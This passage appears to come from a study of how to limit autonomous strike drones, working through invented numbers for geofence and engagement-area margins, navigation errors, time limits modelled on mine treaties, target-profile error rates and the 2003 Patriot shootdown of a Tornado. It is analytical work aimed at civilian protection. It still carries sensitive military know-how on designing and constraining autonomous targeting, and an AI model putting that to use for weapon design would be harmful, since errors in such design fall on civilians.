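The shape of the area also matters. Stevens and Atkins found that moving every side of an irregular polygon inwards can produce an invalid result, in which case the planner has to redraw the area or accept a smaller buffer. A corridor 1 km wide between two villages disappears if each side needs a 524 m buffer. Keep-out zones grow outwards by the same distance, so a village that covers one square kilometre takes about four square kilometres out of the flying area.

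A planner can start with the area the operator needs and add buffers around it, which the CAA calls the "inside out" method, or start with a fixed outer boundary and subtract the buffers, which it calls the "reverse" method. The calculation above uses the reverse method. If the commander insisted on flying over all 200 square kilometres, the outer boundary would have to enclose about 233, and the commander would have to accept that a drone might stray over any of the extra ground.

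### The area for using force

A geofence limits where the aircraft can fly, while an engagement area has to limit where its weapons do harm. If a patrol drone carries a missile with a range of 3 km, it could be 600 m inside its geofence and still hit a vehicle 2.4 km outside it.

The planner can prevent this in two ways, both of which move the edge of the engagement area inwards to allow for the missile's reach and blast. One is to restrict where the drone may be when it fires. To keep every possible impact inside the box, the drone would have to be at least 3 km from the edge, plus an allowance for blast and errors. That leaves only about 51 square kilometres from which it may attack.

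The other way is to restrict where the drone aims. With the warhead's 100 m danger radius, a position error of 30 m and a miss of up to 20 m, the aim point has to be at least 150 m inside the edge. This leaves 191 square kilometres. It is a much better trade-off, but it assumes that the missile goes roughly where the drone aims it. A missile whose guidance fails could land anywhere within its range.

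These figures are invented, but engineers of civil drones face a milder version of the same problem. Young and colleagues' design criteria include the danger that an aircraft could stay inside its limits but throw fast-moving parts beyond them.

Separate areas for flight and attack also protect civilians with less restriction on the drones. A planner who wants to spare the one-square-kilometre village can forbid the drones to aim within 150 m of it. This rule closes only about 1.7 square kilometres to attack, and the drones can still fly overhead. A keep-out geofence around the village would close four square kilometres to flight and protect the village less well, because a drone outside the fence could still fire a missile into it. A planner who worries about crashes may want both limits.

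The difference between the areas matters most when the engagement area is small. An air force that wanted to confine the patrol's attacks to a square of two square kilometres could not use the same square as the geofence. Subtracting the margin would leave the drones a patch about 370 m across, which is too small for their tightest turn at 30 degrees of bank, 566 m across. They would need a flying area several times larger than the ground they may attack.

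### When the drone is wrong about where it is

All these bounds depend on an accurate estimate of the drone's position. If the estimate is 1 km west of the drone's true position, the software will still place the drone inside the boundary as it flies past the eastern edge. The same error shifts the keep-out zones and the engagement area, so one fault can defeat all the area bounds at once. The drone's log will not show any violation, because it uses the same false position.

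EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, tells planners to allow for three kinds of position error. Navigation error is the distance between the drone's actual position and its calculated one. Flight-technical error is how far the drone strays from its intended path, and path-definition error is a mistake in the path itself. The patrol's 30 m has to cover all three. The CAA's sample calculation allows only 7 m for position, position-holding and map errors together, so 30 m is fairly generous while satellite navigation works.

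A drone may lose satellite navigation, because interference is now common around war zones and may well come with the jamming that cuts the drone's radio link. Small practical faults can also make its position less accurate. Geuther and colleagues found that moving the antennas from a lower tray to the top of the drone reduced the position error "by approximately 500%", which presumably means about fivefold.

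When satellite signals fail, a drone can use inertial sensors to estimate its position by adding up its movements. Each estimate starts from the last one, so the error grows. Dill and colleagues wrote in 2016 that inertial sensors could bridge short outages, but that combined satellite and inertial navigation still relied on satellites for long-term stability. They also considered navigation by camera, laser, magnetic field and existing radio signals, and judged that no method had yet shown the reliability a safety-critical system needs. That judgement is ten years old and applied to certified safety equipment, so it is a poor guide to what the best military drones can do now. Camera navigation needs no radio signal, but it does need a clear view of recognizable ground.

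NASA used a network of ground transmitters as a backup in its early work. This suits a test range but not a patrol over enemy-held territory. In the 2020 trials, Safeguard compared two sources of satellite positions and ended the flight if either failed or they disagreed too much. This comparison catches a broken receiver but may miss interference that misleads both receivers in the same way.

If the patrol's position error grows to 1 km, the margin grows from 524 m to 1,494 m. The flying area shrinks to about 119 square kilometres, a loss of 40%. The village's keep-out zone expands from 4 to about 14 square kilometres.

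The planner can subtract the larger margin from the start, which wastes a lot of ground if navigation keeps working, or program the drone to move its turning line inwards as its estimated error grows. If the error rose steadily to 1 km over the hour, the drone would have lost about 28% of the box after 30 minutes. This kind of moving fence is acceptable because it only ever shrinks the permitted area. But it depends on the drone estimating its error accurately, and real errors rarely grow so steadily.

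NASA's rule of ending the flight when navigation fails is sensible over an American test range, but on the patrol it could bring down all four drones as soon as jamming began. A better rule would first end permission to attack, once the estimated navigation error exceeds what the engagement area allows for. The drone would keep flying and try to get home. The drawback is that an enemy could protect its radars by interfering with navigation. A commander who cannot accept this needs drones with better navigation, because relaxing the rule would mean attacking without knowing whether the target is inside the engagement area.

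### Choosing the size and spotting a bad area

The best starting point is the ground where the radars are likely to be. The planner can then remove places where an attack or a crash would be unacceptable, subtract the margins and see whether the remaining area is worth searching.

A busy road is an obvious area to exclude. If 150 of the patrol's 400 civilian vehicles use a main road along the southern edge of the box, barring attacks in a 1 km wide strip there shrinks the box by 10% and removes more than a third of the vehicles from it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many radars park near that road and how many would be missed because they drive out of the smaller area.

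Population maps can mislead planners about where civilians are. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the engineering consultancy Egis, gives the example of one house with five people in a map square 200 m across. The map shows 125 people per square kilometre, although the surroundings fit the official description of a "lightly populated" area, which means fewer than 50. With squares 1 km across, the figure would be five. For an engagement area, the location of the house is more useful than either average.

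Friendly troops are harder to plan around because they move and nobody can update the drones. Soldiers walking at 4 km per hour could get 4 km into the box during the hour out of contact, which is 40% of its width, so drawing the fence around their position at launch is not enough. A better boundary is usually a line that the troops have orders not to cross, with the engagement area on the far side. A visible line such as a river works better than a line of latitude, which troops can easily cross without noticing.

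Terrain affects the floor and may also justify removing ground from the box. For example, a deep valley that the drones' sensors cannot see into enlarges the box but adds little chance of finding a radar.

Plotting the polygon on a map before launch will reveal some mistakes, such as a wrong digit in the first decimal place of a latitude, which moves a corner by at least 11 km, more than the width of the box. A missing village is much harder to spot because the polygon still looks plausible. Fences drawn by software need checking too. When Vagal and colleagues generated 1,309 fences around places in an English town, conventional polygons often enclosed far more ground than the place itself. A keep-out zone that is too large wastes area, and one that is too small leaves part of the protected place exposed.

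The planner can find other faults by simulating the mission. If the drones spend much of their time turning back, the area is too small or too narrow for their speed. Geuther and colleagues used this kind of check in real flights, trying different speeds and heights until the drone could search its 50 m square with few warnings and no terminations. For the patrol, the planner should repeat the simulation with wind from several directions and with satellite navigation failing partway through, because an area that works only in calm air with perfect navigation is not ready to use.

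Many possible targets just outside the engagement area in a mission's records suggest that the planner put the boundary in the wrong place. Repeated warnings along one side could come from unexpected wind or a position error. To tell which, the planner needs evidence that doesn't come from the drone's navigation, such as camera images that show where the drone was.

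## Setting the time limit: how long permission to act stays valid

The patrol's commander permits attacks based on what people knew about the box before the drones lost contact. That knowledge becomes less reliable with time, because a family may return to a farm or a radar may move next to a clinic, and nobody can tell the drones. Boulanin and colleagues treat it as fundamental to an attack's lawfulness that the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings remain valid. A time limit is supposed to end the permission while those assumptions are still reasonable.

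Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when the weapon is activated, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, even if no sensor has detected it yet. Others say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. The difference matters little for a drone that is out of contact, because nobody can make a new judgement when it detects or selects a target, so the judgement made before launch still has to cover the attack.

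At a meeting described in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a speaker said that C-RAM, a system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases, already runs only for limited times. The speaker knew of no reports of civilian harm in 11 years. But this record is weak evidence for what a time limit achieves alone, because C-RAM's computer also constantly receives new information about aircraft in the area, and its commander can switch it off.

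### How fast the picture ages

Suppose a surveillance aircraft sees one of the radars, which then drives off at 30 km/h. After 40 minutes the radar could be anywhere within 20 km of where it was seen. That circle covers about 1,257 square kilometres (π × 20²), more than six times the area of the patrol's box. The area grows with the square of the time, so after 20 minutes it is only a quarter as large.

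This is an upper limit, because a real radar vehicle needs time to pack up and mostly keeps to roads. Still, a radar in the middle of the box could cross the nearest edge in 10 minutes and reach any corner in about 22. After that, the sighting helps little in deciding where to search.

An old sighting of a radar mostly wastes flight time, since the radar remains a military object wherever it parks. Old information about civilians is more serious. Suppose two square kilometres of the box were empty of civilians when last checked, and that groups enter the area at random and independently of each other, twice an hour on average. The chance that no group has entered after *t* hours is then e^(−2t).

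| Time since the last look | Area where the radar could be | Chance that no group has entered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 km² | 85% |
| 15 minutes | 177 km² | 61% |
| 30 minutes | 707 km² | 37% |
| 40 minutes | 1,257 km² | 26% |
| 60 minutes | 2,827 km² | 14% |

A commander who wanted to be 90% sure that no group had entered would have about three minutes. That time runs from the last observation, not from when the link fails. If the last observation was already 20 minutes old when the link failed, a 40-minute limit starting then would allow attacks based on hour-old information.

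The 14% is the chance that the patch has stayed empty. The chance that a strike is harmless is higher, because the warhead's danger circle, 100 m in radius, covers only about 1.6% of the patch. If two groups were scattered at random, roughly 3% of strikes would have one of them inside the circle. The risk would be far higher if the groups arrived along the track where the radar had parked.

The calculation also does not account for groups that leave. If each group stays for ten minutes on average, the chance that the patch is empty at a given moment never drops below about 72%, and most of that drop occurs in the first 15 minutes. A 15-minute limit would then be only slightly safer than a 60-minute one.

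A time limit is most useful against slow, lasting changes, such as families moving back or troops advancing. It does almost nothing to protect passing traffic. A car at 60 km/h crosses the whole danger circle in 12 seconds, and no commander could set a limit that short. The planner has to protect the car another way, such as by barring attacks near the road.

### Flight, search, attack and the last command

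The patrol needs several time limits because flying, searching and attacking become unsafe for different reasons. Suppose its base is 60 km from the near end of the box and each drone has fuel for two hours.

- The *flight limit* is when the drone must be back on the ground. From the far end of the box it has 80 km to fly, which takes about 44 minutes into a wind of 10 metres per second. It has to start home at least that long before the fuel runs out.
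- The *attack limit* ends permission to use force. It should depend on how quickly the commander's information goes out of date.
- The *search limit* ends the hunt for new targets to attack. If a drone detects a radar 8 km away and has to come within 3 km to fire, the approach can take almost three minutes against the wind. The search should end at least that long before the attack limit.
- The *limit since the last valid command* is a countdown that restarts whenever the drone receives a genuine order from its operators.

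A fixed time of day suits an event that planners know about in advance, such as a ceasefire at 14:30. It works less well against jamming, because nobody knows when it will start. A drone with a 14:30 limit could attack without supervision for 55 minutes if its link failed at 13:35, but for only five minutes if the link failed at 14:25. A 20-minute countdown from the last command would reduce the 55 minutes to at most 20. Planners can set both limits and have the drone obey whichever comes first.

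Only an order from someone who has checked a recent picture of the scene should restart the countdown on a drone's permission to act. Radio links often exchange automatic signals to confirm that they are working, and if those signals restart the countdown, the permission can stay valid for hours while nobody looks at the scene. Any brief contact that renews permission later in the mission should also come from someone who has checked a recent picture.

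A time limit short enough to keep civilians safe may be too short for the search. If each drone's sensors cover a strip 1 km wide, the four drones together search 576 square kilometres an hour at their normal speed. One pass over the box would take about 21 minutes, even without turns or overlaps. In 15 minutes they could cover at most 72% of it, and they would have no time to go back for a radar that was switched off during the first pass.

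An enemy radar crew that knows the time limit can also exploit it by switching off its radar, starting to jam and waiting for the drones' permission to expire. The commander still benefits, because a radar that is switched off cannot guide missiles, but the patrol fails if it was sent to destroy the radars.

If a mission needs more time than the attack limit allows, the planner can shrink the engagement area, send more drones or get more recent information just before launch. Extending the limit is the easiest fix but usually the worst, because the commander's judgement must then cover a later period, about which the commander knows less.

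### One hour for a drifting mine

States agreed to time limits for unattended weapons as early as 1907. Hague Convention VIII, which regulates naval mines that explode when a ship touches them, forbids states to lay unanchored mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them stops controlling them. This is a close precedent for a countdown that starts at a drone's last command, since the hour starts when control ends.

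The convention also sets limits that depend on events. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. An equivalent rule for the patrol would end permission to attack whenever a drone leaves its area, however much time remains.

The drafters gave no specific time limit for mines that stay anchored. Warring states promised to do their utmost to make these mines harmless "within a limited time". If they stopped watching the mines, they had to warn shipowners of the danger as soon as military needs allowed.

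An hour is not a suitable limit for drones. In a current of one metre per second, a loose mine drifts 3.6 km in an hour, while one of the patrol's drones flies 144 km. The rule also had large gaps. States whose mines did not meet the standard only had to convert them as soon as possible, and the convention applied only if every state in the war had joined it. According to the study *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, although it has influenced customary law. The drafters also did not say how many mines could fail to become harmless on time.

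### Thirty days and one mine in a thousand

Ninety years later, states did set numerical limits on failure in the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), usually called Amended Protocol II. It is part of the convention under which the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are held, and the United Nations treaty register lists 107 parties to it. The protocol covers mines on land, including *remotely delivered* ones, which aircraft drop or artillery fires.

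A mine can be designed to end its own working life in three ways. A *self-destruction* mechanism destroys the mine. A *self-neutralization* mechanism makes it inoperable but leaves it in one piece. *Self-deactivation* makes it inoperable by permanently using up an essential part, such as the battery.

Remotely delivered anti-personnel mines must have both a self-destruct mechanism and a backup self-deactivation feature. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. Out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 could remain live after a month and up to 10 after four months. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 99% of those.

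The rule for remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines is less strict. They need an effective self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism, with self-deactivation as a backup, only "to the extent feasible". The backup should stop the mine from working once it no longer serves its military purpose, but the drafters set no period or failure rate.

Soldiers may place anti-personnel mines by hand without either mechanism if they fence and mark the area, monitor it to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before leaving. Under the protocol, supervision can therefore replace a time limit. The patrol loses its supervision when it loses the link, so it depends more heavily on the timer.

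The United States has kept its time limit on mines but loosened its limits on where they may be used. In an interim policy of 2 December 2025, the Department of War (2025), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, required every activated mine to be designed to self-destruct within 30 days, with self-deactivation as a backup. The policy sets no express geographic limits and leaves commanders to set restrictions for each operation.

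### How reliable the timers were

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, compares the official reliability of self-destructing mines with what people found after the 1991 Gulf War. The Department of Defense put their reliability at 99.99%, based on tests of nearly 67,000 mines at a proving ground. But according to the Army's field manual, 2–5% fail to self-destruct as intended.

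US forces reported using about 118,000 such mines in the war. At the official rate, about 12 should have failed, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported 1,977 failures. Even without counting the other six sectors, that would be 1.7% of all the mines used, which is much closer to the field manual's figure.

The Department of Defense (2004) called the contractor's data unreliable. The count included 746 anti-tank mines of one type, but US forces had fired only 432 of that type, so the contractor had probably misidentified some objects. The objection is serious, but the department gave the GAO no better count. Excluding all 746 of those mines still leaves 1,231, about a hundred times the expected number. The timers probably did much worse in the desert than on the test range, although nobody can say exactly how much worse.

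Later tests also found failures, but not all of them were dangerous. In one test, 66 of 564 mines failed, including 24 that had never armed, six that exploded early, one that exploded late and one dud that could still explode. A planner needs to know which kinds of failure a failure rate includes, because a timer that ends permission early cuts the mission short, but people may die if the timer never ends it.

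The mines' designers made the timers err on the early side, which is safer. A mine set for four hours may self-destruct at any time after 3 hours and 12 minutes, which is 80% of the setting, and should have done so by the fourth hour. Bomb-disposal staff still normally waited 22 days before approaching a dud of one type whose maximum setting was 15 days. A former Pentagon official told Human Rights Watch that many US officers had privately said they would never use such mines where their own soldiers would operate.

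People on the ground have even less reason to trust a timer, because they cannot see how long it has left. In March 2026, during the Iran war, Iranian state media showed what weapons experts identified as American anti-tank mines. CBS News could not verify the images, and the US military declined to comment. According to TWZ's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026), soldiers can set this type of mine to self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. Someone who finds one cannot tell which setting the soldiers chose.

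A drone's timer ought to be more reliable than a mine's, because it doesn't hit the ground before it starts work and the crew can test it before launch. But if each of the patrol's four drones had a timer that failed 2–5% of the time, the chance that at least one would fail on a mission would be about 8–19%. Adding a second timer to each drone, also with a 5% failure rate, would cut the 19% to about 1%, provided that the two timers failed independently. They would not if both read the same clock, because a fault in that clock could make both fail.

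### What the drone does when time runs out

Boulanin and colleagues suggest that a weapon outside its limits might stop, self-destruct or return to a set area, and the Geneva draft of December 2025 also left the choice open. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air, and each of its realistic options leaves a different danger.

| Action at expiry | Why a planner might choose it | Risk on the ground |
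|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and return | The crew recovers the drone and its records | A crash on the way home brings down a live warhead |
| Hold fire and loiter | The link may come back | The drone may run out of fuel over people |
| Land | The drone stops moving | Enemy soldiers or children may find it with its warhead |
| Disarm | The warhead should not fire even if the software fails | The explosive is still there, and somebody has to dispose of it |
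| Self-destruct | The enemy cannot capture the drone | Blast or wreckage may hit people, and a failed charge leaves a dud |

A drone that holds fire still has a working weapon, but its software prevents it from firing. Disarming makes the weapon itself unable to fire, for example by breaking the firing circuit. If the drone cannot undo this in flight, a software error cannot rearm the weapon, but the operators also cannot give the drone a new target when the link returns.

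Landing may be the worst choice for the patrol. A fixed-wing drone needs a clear strip of ground and would have to find one without help in enemy territory. If its warhead could still explode on contact after landing, the drone would work much like a mine. Amended Protocol II defines a mine partly by what sets it off, so lawyers might well treat the drone as one.

If a drone destroyed itself at a height of 300 m, the warhead's 100 m danger radius would not reach the ground, but the wreckage would. The planner can choose empty ground in advance for the wreckage to fall on, but a drone that has lost navigation may not reach it.

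On the patrol, it is probably best for the drone to disarm at the attack limit and fly home, and to self-destruct over chosen ground only if it cannot get back. A commander who expects the link to return soon might prefer the drone to hold fire for a few minutes before disarming. This would allow the mission to continue if the link returned, but it would mean relying on software to hold fire during those minutes.

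### Clocks, late attacks and batteries

Ordinary clock drift hardly affects the time limit, but human mistakes can shift it by hours. A cheap quartz clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million gains or loses less than a tenth of a second in an hour. If a planner in a country three hours ahead of universal time wants permission to end at 14:30 local time but enters 14:30 as universal time, the drone's permission will last until 17:30 local time.

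A restart in flight may reset the countdown to its full length, and false satellite signals may turn the drone's clock back. The drone should store the elapsed time in memory that survives a restart, and compare the satellite time with a separate onboard clock. If the two disagree, it should use whichever gives the earlier expiry.

An attack already under way when permission expires is harder to deal with. Suppose a missile needs 10 seconds to reach its target and the drone fires one second before the limit. The missile will hit nine seconds after the limit, and the drone may be unable to call it back. The planner has to decide whether the limit applies to firing or to impact. Impact is the better choice because that is when people get hurt. The drone then has to stop firing at least 10 seconds before the limit.

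A drone that dives into its target has a similar problem. Below some height it can no longer pull up, and if it broke off the attack it would just crash beside the target. Its last chance to turn away has to come before the time limit expires, or it cannot obey the Pentagon's rule on attacks it cannot finish in time.

How long permission stays valid depends on the people and vehicles below, so the drone's battery or fuel endurance is a poor basis for the time limit. Planners may use it anyway because the figure is easy to find and the drone is certain to stop eventually. A dead battery is a sensible backup, which is its role in Amended Protocol II for mines that fail to self-destruct on time.

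Suppose an air force gave the patrol's drones permission to attack for as long as their batteries lasted, which was an hour. If engineers then fitted two-hour batteries, the chance that no civilian group had entered the empty patch by the end would fall from 14% to about 2%, without anyone having decided to accept that risk.

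## Choosing the permitted target classes

The patrol's drones are permitted to attack only air-defence radars, but they will attack anything that gives their sensors the same readings as a radar, which may include some civilian vehicles. The box contains a hundred civilian vehicles for every radar, so even if a classifier detects 90% of radars and wrongly flags only 1% of civilian vehicles, fewer than half of its detections would be radars.

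### Turning a class into a profile

Soldiers who fire artillery choose a place and a time, whereas the patrol's commander chooses a kind of object, and the place and time depend on what the sensors detect. *Target profiles* (2019), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, describes this as applying force to a "what" instead of a "where and when". The target profile can refer only to things the weapon's sensors can measure.

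A target profile can differ greatly from the intended class, as it does with landmines. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kg. It is intended for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat is heavy enough to set it off. An anti-vehicle mine may need 150 kg, which excludes most people on foot but not a farmer's tractor.

A drone's designers have more to work with:

- Radio emissions. The drone compares a signal's frequency and pulse pattern with a stored library. This works only while the radar is transmitting.
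- Heat. Some anti-armour munitions look for the heat pattern of a vehicle. If the profile fits hot engines in general, civilian cars match it too.
- Shape. The software compares a camera or radar image with stored outlines. A civilian lorry built on the same chassis as the military vehicle may be hard to tell apart from it.
- Motion. Speed and direction work well for incoming missiles, since few civilian objects fly that fast towards a warship. They are much less useful for vehicles on a road.
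- A learned image classifier. Engineers show the software many labelled pictures, and it adjusts its internal numbers until it labels most of them correctly. Nobody writes down the conditions for a match.

A narrow profile misses some real targets, while a broad one includes more objects that the commander did not intend to target. Designers can narrow a profile by combining sensors. If the patrol's drones required both a radar's signal and its shape, a lorry with a similar outline would fail the signal test, but so would a real radar that had been switched off.

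Learned classifiers are especially hard for a commander to understand. Article 36 points out that the objects that fool them may not look anything like the target to a person. Moyes (2019) proposed prohibiting weapons whose machine-learned profiles leave commanders ignorant of the actual conditions for an attack. Read strictly, this would rule out most image classifiers. But in the earlier *Target profiles*, Moyes accepts that a commander need not know the sensor values, only which objects will trigger an attack. Thorough testing could supply much of that knowledge. It would have to include the civilian objects in the area, because a test on tanks alone cannot reveal whether the software also flags tractors.

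### Why a class error is hard to notice

The drone measures its position and the time, but it infers the target's class. Engineers can test a satellite receiver by placing it at a surveyed point and checking how far off its reading is. No instrument can directly measure whether an object is an air-defence radar, so the software compares sensor data with a profile and produces a label, usually with a score for how well they match.

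If the classifier mistakes a mobile crane for a radar and the score is above the threshold, the drone attacks the crane and records an attack on a permitted class. The area, time and number of attacks may all be correct, so the log can look exactly like that of a successful mission even though the class bound has failed. A false position can also go unnoticed, but a separate navigation method may expose it. A second classifier trained on the same pictures would probably make the same mistake as the first.

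The share of objects with a match score of 0.95 that are actually radars depends partly on what else is in the area, so it may not be 95%. Software trained only to sort pictures into radars and lorries will label a combine harvester as one or the other, unless its designers have added a way to reject unfamiliar objects.

According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on whether the target profile describes only military objectives, whether the sensor detects what the profile needs, whether the software processes it correctly, and whether the strike hits the object that matched. The first condition depends entirely on the people who write the profile. If their profile also describes friendly aircraft, the weapon will select friendly aircraft even when its sensors and software work perfectly.

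### The Tornado that fitted a missile's profile

A US Army Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time. The jet was returning from Iraq, and both crew members were killed. Patriot batteries fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles, and this one's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

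The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them. The object was the Tornado, which had just begun its descent towards its base from about 5,500 m. The computer identified it as an anti-radiation missile because its flight path met the criteria for one. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

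Those criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The criteria also included the lack of a reply to an electronic query. Friendly aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers such queries automatically. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send the encrypted version of the query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler version that all coalition aircraft used. It therefore received no reply from the Tornado, just as it would have received none from an enemy missile.

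The board found that other factors contributed, including the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the planning of aircraft routes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board thought a better picture would have made the crew more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft. It also concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

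The case is only indirect evidence about drones that hunt radars on their own, because the Patriot was defending itself and people made the decision to fire. The profile was also not the only cause, since a working IFF reply would have prevented the attack. Still, the case shows why the patrol's planner should limit the drones' library to the radar types that intelligence staff expect in the box. The drones can also take a second look before attacking, which a crew that believes a missile is coming may feel unable to do.

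Other air-defence systems have made similar errors. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting said Israel's Iron Dome was almost 90% effective at intercepting targets but had sometimes misidentified friendly aircraft as threats.

### Why 99% accuracy on civilian vehicles is not enough

If the drones examine every vehicle in the patrol's box once, the classifier correctly detects 90% of the four radars, or 3.6 on average. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 400 civilian vehicles, or 4 on average. Radars therefore make up 3.6 ÷ (3.6 + 4), or 47%, of the detections.

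With only 40 civilian vehicles in the area, the same classifier would produce 0.4 false detections, and 90% of its detections would be radars.

| Conditions | Radars flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share that are radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patrol, 400 civilian vehicles | 3.6 | 4 | 47% |
| Busy road excluded, 250 vehicles left | 3.6 | 2.5 | 59% |
| Quiet area, 40 vehicles | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90% |
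| 400 vehicles, classifier detects every radar | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 400 vehicles, false flags cut to 0.1% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 90% |
| 400 vehicles, stricter threshold: detects 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 2.4 | 0.4 | 86% |

The second row assumes that all four radars are away from the road. Detecting every radar hardly helps, because the problem is the number of civilian vehicles. Cutting the false flags tenfold has the same effect as cutting the number of vehicles tenfold. A planner can rarely improve the classifier on the day of a mission but may be able to choose a quieter area or hour. A stricter threshold also works, though in the last row the patrol loses a third of its detections.

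Repeated looks can make the result better or worse, depending on the rule for attacking. If the drones examined each vehicle five times and attacked after any match, they would wrongly flag about 20 civilian vehicles, and only 17% of flagged objects would be radars. If they looked twice and required both looks to match, 99% would be radars. Both figures assume that each look is independent, which is unlikely because a crane that resembles a radar now will probably still resemble one ten seconds later. A second look from another direction, or with another kind of sensor, helps more than another frame from the same camera.

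No international rule sets a percentage of certainty that an attacker must reach. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares national standards. Norway's military manual requires that the target be more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith and rules out mere speculation. At 47%, the original patrol narrowly fails even Norway's test. The quiet area passes it and might satisfy the stricter standards.

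These standards concern a particular target, whereas 47% and 90% are averages. If a drone will be out of contact, an average may be the best figure the commander has before launch. Sari argues against any fixed threshold. He thinks the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. On that view, 90% might be enough for a radar that threatens many aircraft but too low for an empty supply vehicle.

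The ICRC applies a different test, considering an attack indiscriminate if the user activates the weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false detection is 98% on the original patrol, with 400 civilian vehicles, and 33% on the quiet one, with 40. The original patrol clearly fails the test. The quiet one is arguable, but a 33% chance would be hard to call unforeseeable.

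### What the engagement cap saves

If each of the four drones carried six missiles and had no cap on attacks, the patrol could attack everything it flagged. On average it would hit about four civilian vehicles and nearly four radars, assuming every missile worked. A cap of one attack per drone would reduce this to about two of each, but the share of mistaken attacks would stay the same.

With the cap, the patrol also destroys only about half the radars it otherwise would. In the quiet area, the cap would hardly change the average result, because the classifier would flag only about four objects anyway.

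The cap mainly protects against a wrong estimate of the error rate. Suppose that at harvest time the classifier flags all 30 beet harvesters in the box because the engineers never tested it on one. Without a cap, the drones could fire all 24 missiles at harvesters, but a cap of one attack per drone would limit them to at most four, even if the planner had not foreseen the harvesters.

A cap for the whole patrol is harder to enforce than a cap for each drone. If the commander allows two attacks in total, each drone has to signal the others when it fires, and jamming may prevent this. The simplest solution is to give only two drones permission to attack, once each, and use the others to search.

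### Harpy and the advantage of a radar's own signal

Choosing a target profile that civilian vehicles can hardly ever match may prevent more mistaken strikes on them than improving an image classifier. Israel's Harpy loitering munition has such a profile because it finds radars by their radio emissions.

The Harpy flies to an assigned area, searches for radio frequencies that its users specified beforehand, and can dive on a matching source without immediate supervision. According to Sari, who relies largely on the manufacturer's account, the Harpy compares each signal with a library of known air-defence systems and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists its range as 200 km and its endurance as nine hours.

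Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), which makes the Harpy, advertises that users can launch the weapon without knowing where the target is. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), claims "remarkable and unmatched mission success in combat" but gives no figures for hits, misses or mistaken attacks.

Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether the kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object is the one to attack. With the Harpy munition, people complete the third task before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets. The munition performs at least part of the other three. Sari considers this delegation modest because the hostile signal that the munition detects also defines the target class.

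Sari contrasts this with the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. According to Rafael, the bomb uses deep learning before the strike to learn what a type of target looks like. It then identifies targets on camera by visible features that usually go with that type, so a match is only as reliable as the link between the features and the type. Normally, an operator assigns a target to each bomb. Sari also considers a version that searches by itself for targets whose location is unknown, which would leave much more of the verification to the machine.

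Ordinary lorries do not transmit like air-defence radars, so a signal profile would rule out nearly all of the patrol's 400 civilian vehicles. Suppose the box contains two civilian transmitters, each with a 5% chance of matching the profile. If every radar is transmitting and the drones detect 90% of them, 97% of detections will be radars. If only half of the radars transmit during the patrol, that share falls only to 95%, but the drones will find fewer than two radars on average.

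A profile based on radar signals may not distinguish friendly radars from enemy ones if both armies use the same type. The drones will then depend on the engagement area to keep them away from friendly radars.

Enemies can switch off their radars, which gives manufacturers a reason to add other sensors. The Mini Harpy has both a radio seeker and a camera that works in visible and infrared light. Watts and Bode cited reports that it could attack fully autonomously with the seeker, but that a person guided it when it used the camera. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) now claims "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". IAI's product page offers either human control or fully autonomous operation.

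According to the trade publication Army Recognition, if the radar goes silent, the munition can switch to its camera and hit the battery's launchers or support vehicles. This deals with the main weakness of a signal profile, but it also changes the target class in flight. A support vehicle may look much like a civilian lorry, so the planner must again count the hundreds of lorries and cars as possible false targets. The planner should treat the camera's targets as a separate class, with its own error rates, and exclude that class if the commander approved only radars.

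### Changed scenery and decoys

All these percentages depend on conditions. Suppose engineers measured the patrol's classifier in summer, and snow then lowers its detection rate to 70% and raises its false-flag rate to 3%. In the original box it would flag 2.8 radars and 12 civilian vehicles, so 19% of detections would be correct. In the quiet area, with 40 vehicles, 70% would be correct, which is still better than in the original box but below the 90% on which the commander based the decision.

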